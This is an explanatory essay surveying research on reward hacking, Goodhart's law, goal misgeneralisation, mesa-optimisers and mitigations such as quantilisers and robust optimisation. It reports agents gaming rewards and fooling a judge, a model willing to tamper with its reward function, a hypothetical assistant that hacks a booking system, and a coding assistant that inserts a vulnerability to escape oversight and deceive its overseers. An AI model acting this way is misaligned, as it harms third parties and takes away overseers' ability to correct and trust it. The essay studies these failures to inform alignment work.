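Finding a search failure doesn't show that the objective is correct. Suppose a run on the two-peak objective stalls at a proxy score of 0.5. Because the honest peak scores 1, an engineer using the test would conclude that the search needs improving, but the improved search may then find the faulty peak. Similarly, if beam search misses a correct translation that scores higher than its own output, the engineer would conclude that a better search is needed, but a perfect search may return an empty translation.

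Engineers also tend to run the test only after a bad result. If the search stops at a good solution, they see no mistake to investigate, and errors elsewhere in the objective go unnoticed. Scoring known bad solutions as well would catch some of these errors. For instance, anyone could have compared the score of an empty translation with that of a good one without developing an exact search algorithm.

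### Three grid worlds, three diagnoses

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used GRPO to train language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to act in small grid environments described in text. Each environment has an observed reward, used for training, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wants. They concluded that the models locked into locally rewarding behaviour before they found safer alternatives. The same test gave different results in each of three environments.

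In Island Navigation the two rewards are identical. Reaching the goal earns about 45, but most of the trained models headed for the water. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward and entering the water ends the episode, so drowning quickly scores better than wandering without reaching the goal. The search failed even though the objective was right. One run of the largest model learned to reach the goal.

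In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, and it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step on and off a single arrow, which gave an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. A much larger model with no training on the task completed laps, earning an observed reward of 24.1 and a hidden reward of 48.4. Under the test, this is strictly a search failure, because laps earn a higher observed reward. But laps add only about 2 to the observed reward while adding about 48 to the hidden reward, so the main fault is in the objective, which gives the agent almost no incentive to prefer them.

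The Absent Supervisor environment can show both a search failure and an error in the objective. A shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty, but the penalty enters the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. If the agent takes the shortcut under supervision, the search has failed, since the longer route would earn more. Without a supervisor, the shortcut earns the most observed reward, so the error is in the objective.

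Çağatan and Zhao tried to improve exploration with finer-grained credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and an entropy bonus. None of these stopped the models from settling on the exploits. A small entropy bonus had no visible effect, and one ten times larger made the outputs incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao present this as evidence that the problem resists standard remedies, but even perfect exploration could do little in Boat Race, because an agent that tried both the exploit and the intended behaviour would receive almost the same reward for each.

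### Equal scores from different searches

The searches compared so far reached different scores. Scott Garrabrant, who helped devise the four variants of Goodhart's law, asked whether the kind of search matters even when the proxy score is the same. Let $U$ be the proxy and $V$ the true value. One method samples points at random until one has $U$ close to some high value $u$. The other improves points by local search on $U$ and keeps those that end with $U$ close to $u$. Garrabrant asked which method gives the higher average $V$.

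Garrabrant suspected that local search would do worse in systems that optimise a model of human approval. If people look through many designs that were not optimised for approval, their approval may be a good sign of quality, but a local search on approval itself could find small changes that win approval without improving the design.

Whether random sampling or local search returns more faulty solutions depends on the shape of the proxy. Random sampling finds a fault in proportion to the space the fault occupies at the chosen score, while local search finds it in proportion to the size of its basin, the set of starting points that lead to it. Suppose that good solutions with the required score cover 1% of the space and faulty ones cover 0.01%, but the slopes around the faulty ones lead local search to them from 10% of all starting points. Random sampling then returns a faulty solution about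 1% of the time and local search 10% of the time. If instead faulty solutions cover as much space as good ones but no slope leads to them from outside, random sampling returns a faulty one half the time and local search almost never does.

Two researchers compared sampling with gradient search on small neural networks. They trained one network on random data and treated its output as the true value. They then trained a second network, the proxy, to copy the first from 50 sampled points. Next, they drew a million points, took 50 gradient steps on the proxy from each, and compared the original and optimised points within narrow bands of proxy score. Averaged over ten repetitions, the optimised points fairly consistently had worse true values than original points with similar proxy scores.

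Training the proxy to match the true function's slopes at the sampled points, instead of its values, reversed the result. This is probably because gradient search follows the proxy's slopes, which can point the wrong way even when its values are nearly right. The experiment was informal and used tiny networks, so it shows that either outcome is possible, but not which one is typical for a large reward model.

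As a check, the researchers also drew 100 random points and kept the one with the highest proxy score, a method called best-of-n. Points chosen this way had the same true values as ordinary random samples with equal proxy scores. Theory predicts this because the selection depends only on the score. Any harm from best-of-n therefore comes from reaching higher scores, whereas gradient search can also do harm by finding points with lower true values at the same score.

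### Weights, selections and prompts

A developer can optimise a language model by changing its weights, selecting among its outputs or revising its prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares the three methods using an example model with five possible outputs and two alternative proxies.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
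| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. For changes to the weights, Wahi uses the best policy under a KL penalty and gradually weakens the penalty. Selection is best-of-n with up to 4,096 draws. A formula that can shift probability only along the order from a to e stands in for prompts, with a limit on how far it can go. The expected true reward starts at 0.31 and ends at these values:

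| What changes | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompt | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With proxy A, optimisation helps at first because it moves probability from a to c before the search reaches d and e. Expected true reward peaks at 0.68 with eight draws. With proxy B, eight draws give an expected true reward of 0.003, because output a is almost certain to be among them and is selected whenever it appears. The limit on the prompt prevents the worst result with proxy A but does not protect against a proxy error on an output the model already produces half the time.

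This also shows why staying close to the original model isn't always safer. Wahi gives an example in which one policy moves about 20 times as far from the start as another, measured by KL divergence, but exploits the proxy less because it moves away from the overrated output. Distance does set a limit on the damage. If the proxy's error varies over a range of width $M$, a policy at KL divergence $d$ can change the average error by at most

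$$M\sqrt{d/2}.$$

At a divergence of 0.02, for example, the limit is a tenth of $M$. The limit holds for all three methods, but only if the developer measures how the outputs change. Limiting the length of a prompt edit isn't enough, since one added line can change the model's behaviour completely.

Wahi ran no new experiments on language models and used an invented formula in place of prompts. Wahi had earlier observed a more concrete case, in which a revised prompt copied a judging model's preferred vocabulary. This raised the judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

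Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared search methods on simulated sets of rules with known flaws, which people had later corrected. Each method had the same number of attempts to find strategies that scored well. Reinforcement learning found 61% of the known flaws, best-of-n 54%, an evolutionary search over prompts 53% and repeated prompting 43%. When the researchers counted only the first strategy each method found, reinforcement learning and the evolutionary search were almost level, at 44% and 43%. These totals don't show whether the methods found the same flaws, which a developer would need to know before using one search to check an objective meant for another.

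### Errors that help

Reward errors can also improve a search. The three-action agent that settled on a mediocre action needed over 5,000 steps before it chose the best action half the time. If the designer mistakenly scores the mediocre action at 0.2, the same as the bad action, instead of 0.6, this takes only about 650 steps, because the policy no longer gains reward by favoring the mediocre action over the bad one.

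Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, turn this effect into a theory of which errors matter for policy gradient. They sort errors by how they affect the growth of the true reward:

- Harmful errors give a bad output a high score, so that the policy learns to produce it. A middling score can also do harm if the policy produces the bad output more often than the best one, because the policy can stall there.
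- Benign errors concern outputs that score below the policy's average anyway, or that the policy almost never produces.
- Beneficial errors give a low score to a mediocre output that would otherwise trap the policy.

They prove that a beneficial error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best output starts out rare enough, but the guaranteed saving grows slowly as that output gets rarer. Ignoring constants, if the best output's initial probability is $p$, training takes at least $p^{-14/13}$ with the exact reward and at most $p^{-1}$ with the error. At $p = 0.001$ these bounds differ by a factor of only 1.7, although the actual saving can be much larger, as in the example above. The proof also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a simplified policy.

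The same error can help one search method and hurt another. A low score for a mediocre output may keep policy gradient from getting stuck on it, but it makes best-of-n worse whenever the best output is not among the draws, because the scores no longer separate the mediocre output from a bad one. Errors in rare outputs are benign only for a while, since the theorem requires the outputs' starting probability to be exponentially small in the length of training. In Wahi's example, output e starts with a probability of 0.5% and becomes nearly the only output that best-of-n returns.

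Shang and colleagues used the theory to design a new measure of reward-model accuracy, which ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse responses score below the language model's average. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, and the new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

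In another experiment, a model with 1.7 billion parameters had to meet two requirements in each response. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a point only if the response met both. When one requirement was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some cases with one easy requirement, however, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

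### Flat peaks and accurate rewards

A developer who can't correct every error in a reward might still steer the search towards places where the reward is accurate. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this with a penalty on steepness. If $J(\phi)$ is the expected proxy reward for parameters $\phi$, training maximises

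$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The argument is that the penalty steers training towards flat peaks, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the reward, so similar outputs should earn similar proxy rewards. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar outputs, a large jump in the proxy between two of them must be an error. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses can differ by at most 0.5, but their proxy rewards differ by 3. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the higher-scoring response a 95% chance of being preferred, when the real chance is at most 62%.

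The experiments are consistent with this account. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model to summarise posts, the reward model's error on the current outputs fell as the gradient shrank. They also compared the steepness penalty with the usual KL penalty on school mathematics problems. The judge, a small language model, was given the correct answer but was easy to fool. The table shows true accuracy after training.

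| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Steepness penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and its gradient grew as the hacking began. The steepness penalty also helped with a learned reward model: a model with 3 billion parameters beat reference responses 59.2% of the time, against 52.8% with the KL penalty. The same language model judged these comparisons and supplied the preferences used to train the reward model, so the result is direct evidence of that model's preferences, not people's.

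The theory assumes that outputs vary continuously, which is not true of text, and that the true reward has no sudden jumps. In mathematics, changing a single digit can make an answer wrong, so the correct solution may be a sharp peak. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the penalty could favour a flat peak that is wrong. They did not see this happen, but a reward model that always gives higher scores to an authoritative tone might have such a peak.

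## What follows for giving goals to machines

A system may pursue a different goal from the one its designer intended, even if the objective is perfect and the search reaches its global optimum on the training data. The objective scores what a system does in training, and two systems with the same score can behave differently in situations that training did not include.

### Many solutions with the same score

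Suppose a classifier receives 20 yes-or-no features and the training data cover 1,000 of the 1,048,576 possible combinations. Then $2^{1{,}047{,}576}$ functions fit every training label, and only one is also right on all the other combinations. In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification. They trained networks that differed only in their random starting points. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their performance varied on stress tests, such as altered photographs.

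Gradient descent tends to find the simple functions among these, which is why networks usually do well on new cases. But Maier and colleagues point out that the same tendency favours shortcuts. If most photographs of insects show them on leaves, a network may learn to recognise leaves and then miss an insect on a bare table.

An agent that has learned a shortcut can also appear to be pursuing a goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent gets past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well but ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the training objective only during training. Unlike the faulty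 score that the CoastRunners boat exploited, the CoinRun reward was correct, and the agent lost reward by ignoring the coin.

Varying the coin's position in training separates the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level, but a few varied levels may do little to favor the first goal over the second. If the coin is elsewhere in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs to the end still earns about 99% of the available reward.

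*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a similar failure in language models. The researchers trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Every label was right, but the models learned to favour that position, even on kinds of data they had not seen in training. Further training without the bias reversed the change, though unevenly. Choosing A takes no skill, so this is better evidence of underspecification than of a model competently pursuing the wrong goal.

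Narrow training can also have much broader effects. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes research in which fine-tuning a language model on one narrow subject, such as harmful advice or reward hacking, made it misbehave in many unrelated areas. The training examples in these experiments were themselves bad, which a designer could have noticed, but the CoinRun levels contained no such warning sign.

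### Objectives inside the model

A trained model may itself search for actions that score well on some internal objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *The Inner Alignment Problem*, call such a model a mesa-optimizer. The designer chooses the base objective, $O_{\text{base}}$, but training only selects parameters $\theta$ by the behaviour they produce:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta E\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \quad\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi E\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

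The learned objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$, affects the score only through the policy $\pi_\theta$. Learned objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training therefore get the same score.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds. If nothing else turns on the lamp, a system whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is light behave identically. The training data contain evidence that the reward comes from the lamp, since it arrives ten seconds after the press. But the search compares behaviour, so it does not favour the system whose goal is light.

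The learned objective can differ from the base objective in several ways. A cleaning robot's learned objective might be to sweep as many dusty floors as possible, in which case it would scatter the dust again if it could. The objective might be to get dust into its vacuum cleaner, and the robot might discover that the soil in a potted plant is a richer source. Or the objective might be to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and the robot might clean only because it wrongly believes that this destroys the dirt. That last robot would stop cleaning once it learned otherwise. Its poor reasoning hides a bad objective, much as beam search hid the high scores that the translation network gave to empty translations.

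Simple proxies may also take less computation to pursue. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of having children twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain needs much less thought to avoid stubbing its toe. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect more pressure towards proxies in complex environments, and warn that penalising a model for slow computation could add to that pressure.

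This theory applies only to models that pursue an internal objective, and many may not. Halberstadt (2021), in *The evaluation function of an AI is not its aim*, considers whether a much stronger version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained to predict text, would hack the internet and make all articles identical so that its predictions came true. He thinks this is unlikely because hacking would not improve the predictions until the model was very good at it, so gradual training has no path to it and would face something like the gap in the Jump function. This makes that particular plan less worrying, but it also means that an objective might not become the system's goal even if it perfectly described what people want.

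### The dispute over reward

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward "is not the optimization target" of a trained agent. In a policy gradient update, the reward determines how strongly training reinforces the agent's action. This process does not require the agent to represent or want the reward.

Suppose an agent has learned to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and a maze contains a blueberry worth 100. If the agent never enters the maze, training can't reinforce going for the blueberry. According to Turner, an agent that understood its own training might even avoid the maze, because eating the blueberry would change what it wants. Critics reply that an agent that could predict such a large update could also predict the large reward, and that an agent that plans by predicted reward would go for the blueberry.

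A more general reply is that strong enough training selects for policies that get reward, whatever goals the agent had earlier. Agarwal and colleagues' convergence theorem supports this for small problems with exact gradients. The reply depends mainly on exploration, because the theorem assumes that training covers every state and that the policy never entirely stops trying any action. The three-action agent was slow to adopt an action that it rarely tried, and a language model may never sample the equivalent response.

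Even where the reply succeeds, it shows only what the agent does in training. An agent that likes blueberries, one that wants reward and one that wants to please its trainers could all collect the blueberry. Training can distinguish them only where their goals call for different actions. Their goals do so in a flawed environment, where agents get the highest reward by satisfying the grader without doing the task. Anthropic's model trained on 80 flawed environments became willing to tamper with its own reward function, which fits this account, but the experiment can't establish what the model wanted.

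### Treating the written objective as evidence

One response is for the machine to treat the objective it receives as evidence about the true goal instead of as the goal itself. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the machine assumes that the designer chose an objective that worked well in the environments they had in mind. Let $V_r(\tilde r)$ be the true value, under goal $r$, of what the machine does in those environments when it optimises the written objective $\tilde r$. The assumed probability that a designer with goal $r$ writes $\tilde r$ is

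$$P(\tilde r \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta V_r(\tilde r)}}{\sum_{r'} e^{\beta V_r(r')}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal.

Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot on maps where a shortcut across grass saves time worth 10 points. Crossing does 50 points of damage if the grass is fragile, and the robot initially assigns that a 50% probability. The designer's objective has no penalty for crossing grass. With $\beta = 0.1$, a designer would leave out the penalty 73% of the time if the grass were tough and 1.8% of the time if it were fragile. The robot therefore lowers its probability that the grass is fragile to 2.4%.

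After deployment, the robot comes to a similar shortcut across lava. No test map contained lava, so a penalty for it would not have changed the robot's behaviour in testing. The lack of a penalty is therefore not evidence that lava is harmless, so the probability of damage stays at 50%.

| Shortcut | Probability of damage | Value by the written objective | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 2.4% | 10 | 8.8 |
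| Lava | 50% | 10 | −15 |

The robot crosses the grass and goes around the lava, but this result depends on its prior. If the prior made lava equally likely to add or subtract 50 points, the two possibilities would cancel out and the robot would take the shortcut. The 2017 method therefore combines this inference with risk-averse planning. Its tests in simple grid worlds support the mechanism, but not its use at the scale of a language model, where nobody can list the possible goals.

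Anca Dragan, who helped develop the method, used the lava example in a talk after moving to Google DeepMind. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), she recommends that models keep their uncertainty about the reward instead of settling on a single estimate. For example, a model that receives feedback that a little persuasion is welcome should remain unsure whether a lot of it is. But she warns that even a model that keeps its uncertainty will infer the wrong goal from systematically biased feedback.

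In one of Dragan's examples, a user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's reservation, and the user, who sees only that they have a table, approves. Suppose the assistant wrongly assumes that users know what it did, and that they would approve 90% of the time if they accepted such hacking and 10% if they did not. Each approval then multiplies its estimated odds that users accept hacking by nine. After five approvals the odds have grown by a factor of 59,049, although the approvals contain no information about whether users accept hacking.

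Asking a capable language model what people want might avoid some of this. Dragan finds the idea promising but points out that models can give opposite answers to the same moral question depending on whether they have to explain themselves. She no longer worries much that a capable model won't know that people dislike an action, but she is concerned that developers have no reliable way to turn this knowledge into the training objective.

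### Optimising less

A designer who can't correct the objective can limit how far the search optimises it. Early stopping and KL penalties both do this. Karwowski and colleagues choose when to stop using a bound on how far the proxy and the true reward differ. Jessica Taylor proposed another method, the quantiliser, in 2016. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction $q$.

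The method limits expected harm without any knowledge of where the proxy is wrong. Picking from the top fraction $q$ multiplies the probability of any action by at most $1/q$. If $c$ is any cost that is never negative, then

$$E_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,E_{\text{base}}[c].$$

If a person would take a disastrous action once in a million times, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ takes it at most once in 10,000 times. A system that always chose the highest-scoring action might take it every time.

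This is a stronger guarantee than a KL penalty gives. The policy described earlier, which exploits a heavy-tailed error while its KL divergence stays near 0.00015, makes some outputs ten million times as likely. A 1% quantiliser could make them at most 100 times as likely, even though its KL divergence is much larger, at about 4.6. Best-of-n has a similar limit, since choosing from $n$ draws makes any given output at most $n$ times as likely.

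The main objection is that the guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If the base already does harm 5% of the time, a 1% quantiliser may do harm every time. The method also can't use good plans that are extremely rare in the base distribution. If a system quantilises each step separately, the limit on how much more likely harm can become multiplies with each step. With $q = 0.1$ and ten steps, a disastrous sequence can become ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution, so the designer would need to rank whole plans instead.

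### The case for a general limit

Maier and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. They reason that the proxy objective always differs from the true goal, and that nobody can find out in advance where optimising it becomes harmful. They also expect strong optimisation to favour systems that acquire resources and resist correction, because such systems can score well on many objectives. If so, developers might discover the harm only when they could no longer reverse it. They suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity.

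An important step in this argument is the claim that strong Goodhart, in which further optimisation lowers the true goal, is a plausible default. Maier and colleagues think that avoiding this outcome requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal, which they consider unlikely for complex human preferences because the error can grow along many dimensions.

The first reason does not hold in general, as the paper's own summary of the mathematics shows. The weak form lies between the benign and strong forms. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example of it, the goal is bounded and the error is exponential, so the error has the heavier tail, but the expected goal levels off instead of falling. Optimisation can push the expected goal below that of a random choice only if the error depends on the goal.

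A proxy's error could plausibly depend on the goal. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a website sacrificed well-being because doing so freed resources for revenue, so the error was largest where an important part of the goal was smallest. But this argument is about how the proxy came to be wrong, and it needs evidence for each kind of proxy. If we don't know the tails of the distributions, we should be unsure which form of Goodhart's law applies rather than expect the strong form.

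A limit on training can be justified even if harm is unlikely, as long as the possible harm is large enough. Suppose more training has a 95% chance of a gain of 1 and a 5% chance of a loss of 100. Its expected value is −4.05. On this argument, the right limit depends on how large the loss could be and whether anyone could undo it, so the limit can be much looser for a chatbot that overuses emojis than for a system that controls a power grid.

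It is also hard to set a limit on optimisation without knowing the point at which harm begins. Developers can sometimes measure this point, as Gao and colleagues did with a gold reward model, but doing so requires a trusted measure of the true goal, and the result may not hold for a new system. There is also no single measure of the amount of optimisation, since Wahi's example showed that a larger KL divergence need not mean more exploitation of the proxy.

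### When caution may backfire

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that staying close to a reference policy could also make later training more dangerous. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter language model directly on AI feedback comparing responses, using three strengths of penalty for departing from the reference. They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems, with the average score of three reward models as the reward, and compared its reward with its true accuracy. Their measure of hacking damage adds up the periods in which reward, relative to its starting value, exceeds accuracy relative to its own.

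| Strength of the penalty | Hacking damage |
|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 |

Sahoo and colleagues attribute the pattern to a loss of diversity. They argue that the more cautious models produce a narrower range of responses, and that further training quickly leads them to the places where the reward models are unreliable. However, the models' entropy was almost the same at all three penalty strengths, between 0.81 and 0.82. The proof meant to support this explanation also contradicts it, because it shows that a stronger penalty raises entropy or leaves it unchanged.

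The result is weak evidence. The paper gives no error bars, and three unrelated numbers would come out in increasing order one time in six. The strength of the first penalty also sets the strength of another penalty in the second phase, so the first phase may not be the only cause of the damage. The damage measure also looks unstable: for the least cautious model, the gap between reward and accuracy reached about minus three million, possibly because the calculation divides by a starting value that can be close to zero. Repeating the experiment with several runs per setting and the same second phase for every model would test the claim properly. For now, the result justifies checking what a cautious first phase does to later training, but not avoiding one.

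### Optimising for the worst plausible goal

A designer can specify a set of possible true goals and train the system to do well under the worst of them, instead of trusting the proxy less everywhere. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider all rewards that have a correlation of $r$ with the proxy over the behaviour of a reference policy, and look for the policy with the highest return under the least favourable of these rewards.

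The worst case has an exact formula. Scale every reward so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1 under the reference policy. Any reward in the set is then $r$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a second part that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The least favourable second part penalises whatever the new policy does more often than the reference policy, apart from the changes that raise the proxy. If $P$ is the new policy's average proxy reward, its worst-case return is

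$$r\,P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}.$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's. Each state-action pair has a ratio, which is the new policy's share of visits to that pair divided by the reference policy's share. $\chi^2$ is the variance of this ratio under the reference policy.

Suppose that $r = 0.4$ and two policies both have $P = 2$. If the first has $\chi^2 = 5$ and the second has $\chi^2 = 4.25$, their worst-case returns are −0.12 and 0.34. The second policy earns the same proxy reward with fewer unnecessary changes, so it is guaranteed to be better than the reference policy if the true reward is in the set. The guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward could be.

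Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO, from *Correlated Proxies*, which optimises the proxy but penalises departures from the situations the reference policy visits. Three of the five environments are versions of Pan and colleagues' traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. In the language-model task, a larger reward model supplies the true reward. In the table, the reference policy scores 0, and the worst-case returns exclude situations that policy never encountered.

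| Environment | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min optimises the worst case and, as expected, has the better worst case in every row. Part of the gain comes from estimating the visits more accurately. When Liu and colleagues gave ORPO the same improved estimates, its worst case in the tomato task rose to −1.1, better than max-min's. Max-min earned a lower true reward than ORPO in three of the five environments. However, that comparison favours ORPO because it used the setting that gave the highest true reward, and a designer could not measure true reward in practice.

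All the worst-case returns for max-min are below zero, so the guarantee does not rule out a policy worse than the reference. Max-min did produce such policies in practice when the assumed correlation was unsuitable. In the tomato task, the reference policy has a true reward of 5.96 on the original scale. Max-min reached 8.24 when it assumed a correlation of 0.4, but only 0.13 with 0.1 and 0.16 with 0.7. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate value, but they know of no principled way to choose the best value.

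A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which excludes many implausible rewards. On the pandemic task, it raised the true reward to 3.65. It also gives the designer the weights of the worst-case reward, which show which features a policy is most vulnerable to. For the traffic policies, most of the weight usually fell on the distance between cars. But the known features have to include the one that matters. The pandemic proxy leaves out political cost, and when Liu and colleagues added this feature to the evaluation, the policy's worst-case return fell from 0.65 to −0.17.

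### Revising the objective

Designers already revise objectives when they see a system fail. This works only if someone notices the failure by means other than the proxy, works out whether the objective or the search caused it, and corrects it before the system does too much damage. Identifying the cause matters because, as Booth and colleagues found, a reward changed to compensate for a poor search can fail under a better search.

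Suppose a system does something harmful in one session out of 1,000 and people review a random 1% of sessions. They need to review about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. By the time they catch the first, the system will have failed about 100 times on average. That may be acceptable in exchange for a better objective if each failure is a badly written summary, but not if a single failure could destroy a hospital's records, because the review would come too late to prevent the damage.

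Reviewers must also be able to recognise a failure. In the restaurant example, someone who reads only the conversation would approve, because the failure is visible only in the changes to the booking system. Even good monitors don't help if people ignore them, as happened at Anthropic when reviewers dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments. And if developers train the system to avoid setting off a monitor, the monitor becomes part of the proxy, and the system may learn to hide the failure instead of avoiding it.

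Dragan describes how revision could fail for a programming assistant. The people who approve changes to a company's code overlook subtle faults, so the assistant learns to produce changes that get deployed instead of changes that work. Later the company lets it run experiments without a person checking each change. It could then best achieve its learned goal by inserting a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without oversight. If the assistant wrongly believed people wanted this, it would have no reason to hide it and they could correct it, but if it knew they would object, it would have a reason to deceive them.

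The system can also change the conditions that the objective was written for. Maier and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system whose suggestions alter what its users like. If a designer revises the objective to match last month's users, it may already be out of date. Correcting the objective also does not guarantee that the system's behaviour will be corrected. The language models that had learned to favour answer A recovered unevenly when trained on unbiased questions.

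Revision therefore works best for failures that are frequent enough to find, visible to the people checking, and easy to undo. Someone has to check irreversible actions before they happen. Dragan wants developers to train models to ask for oversight before making consequential decisions, which would require the models to recognise which decisions are consequential.
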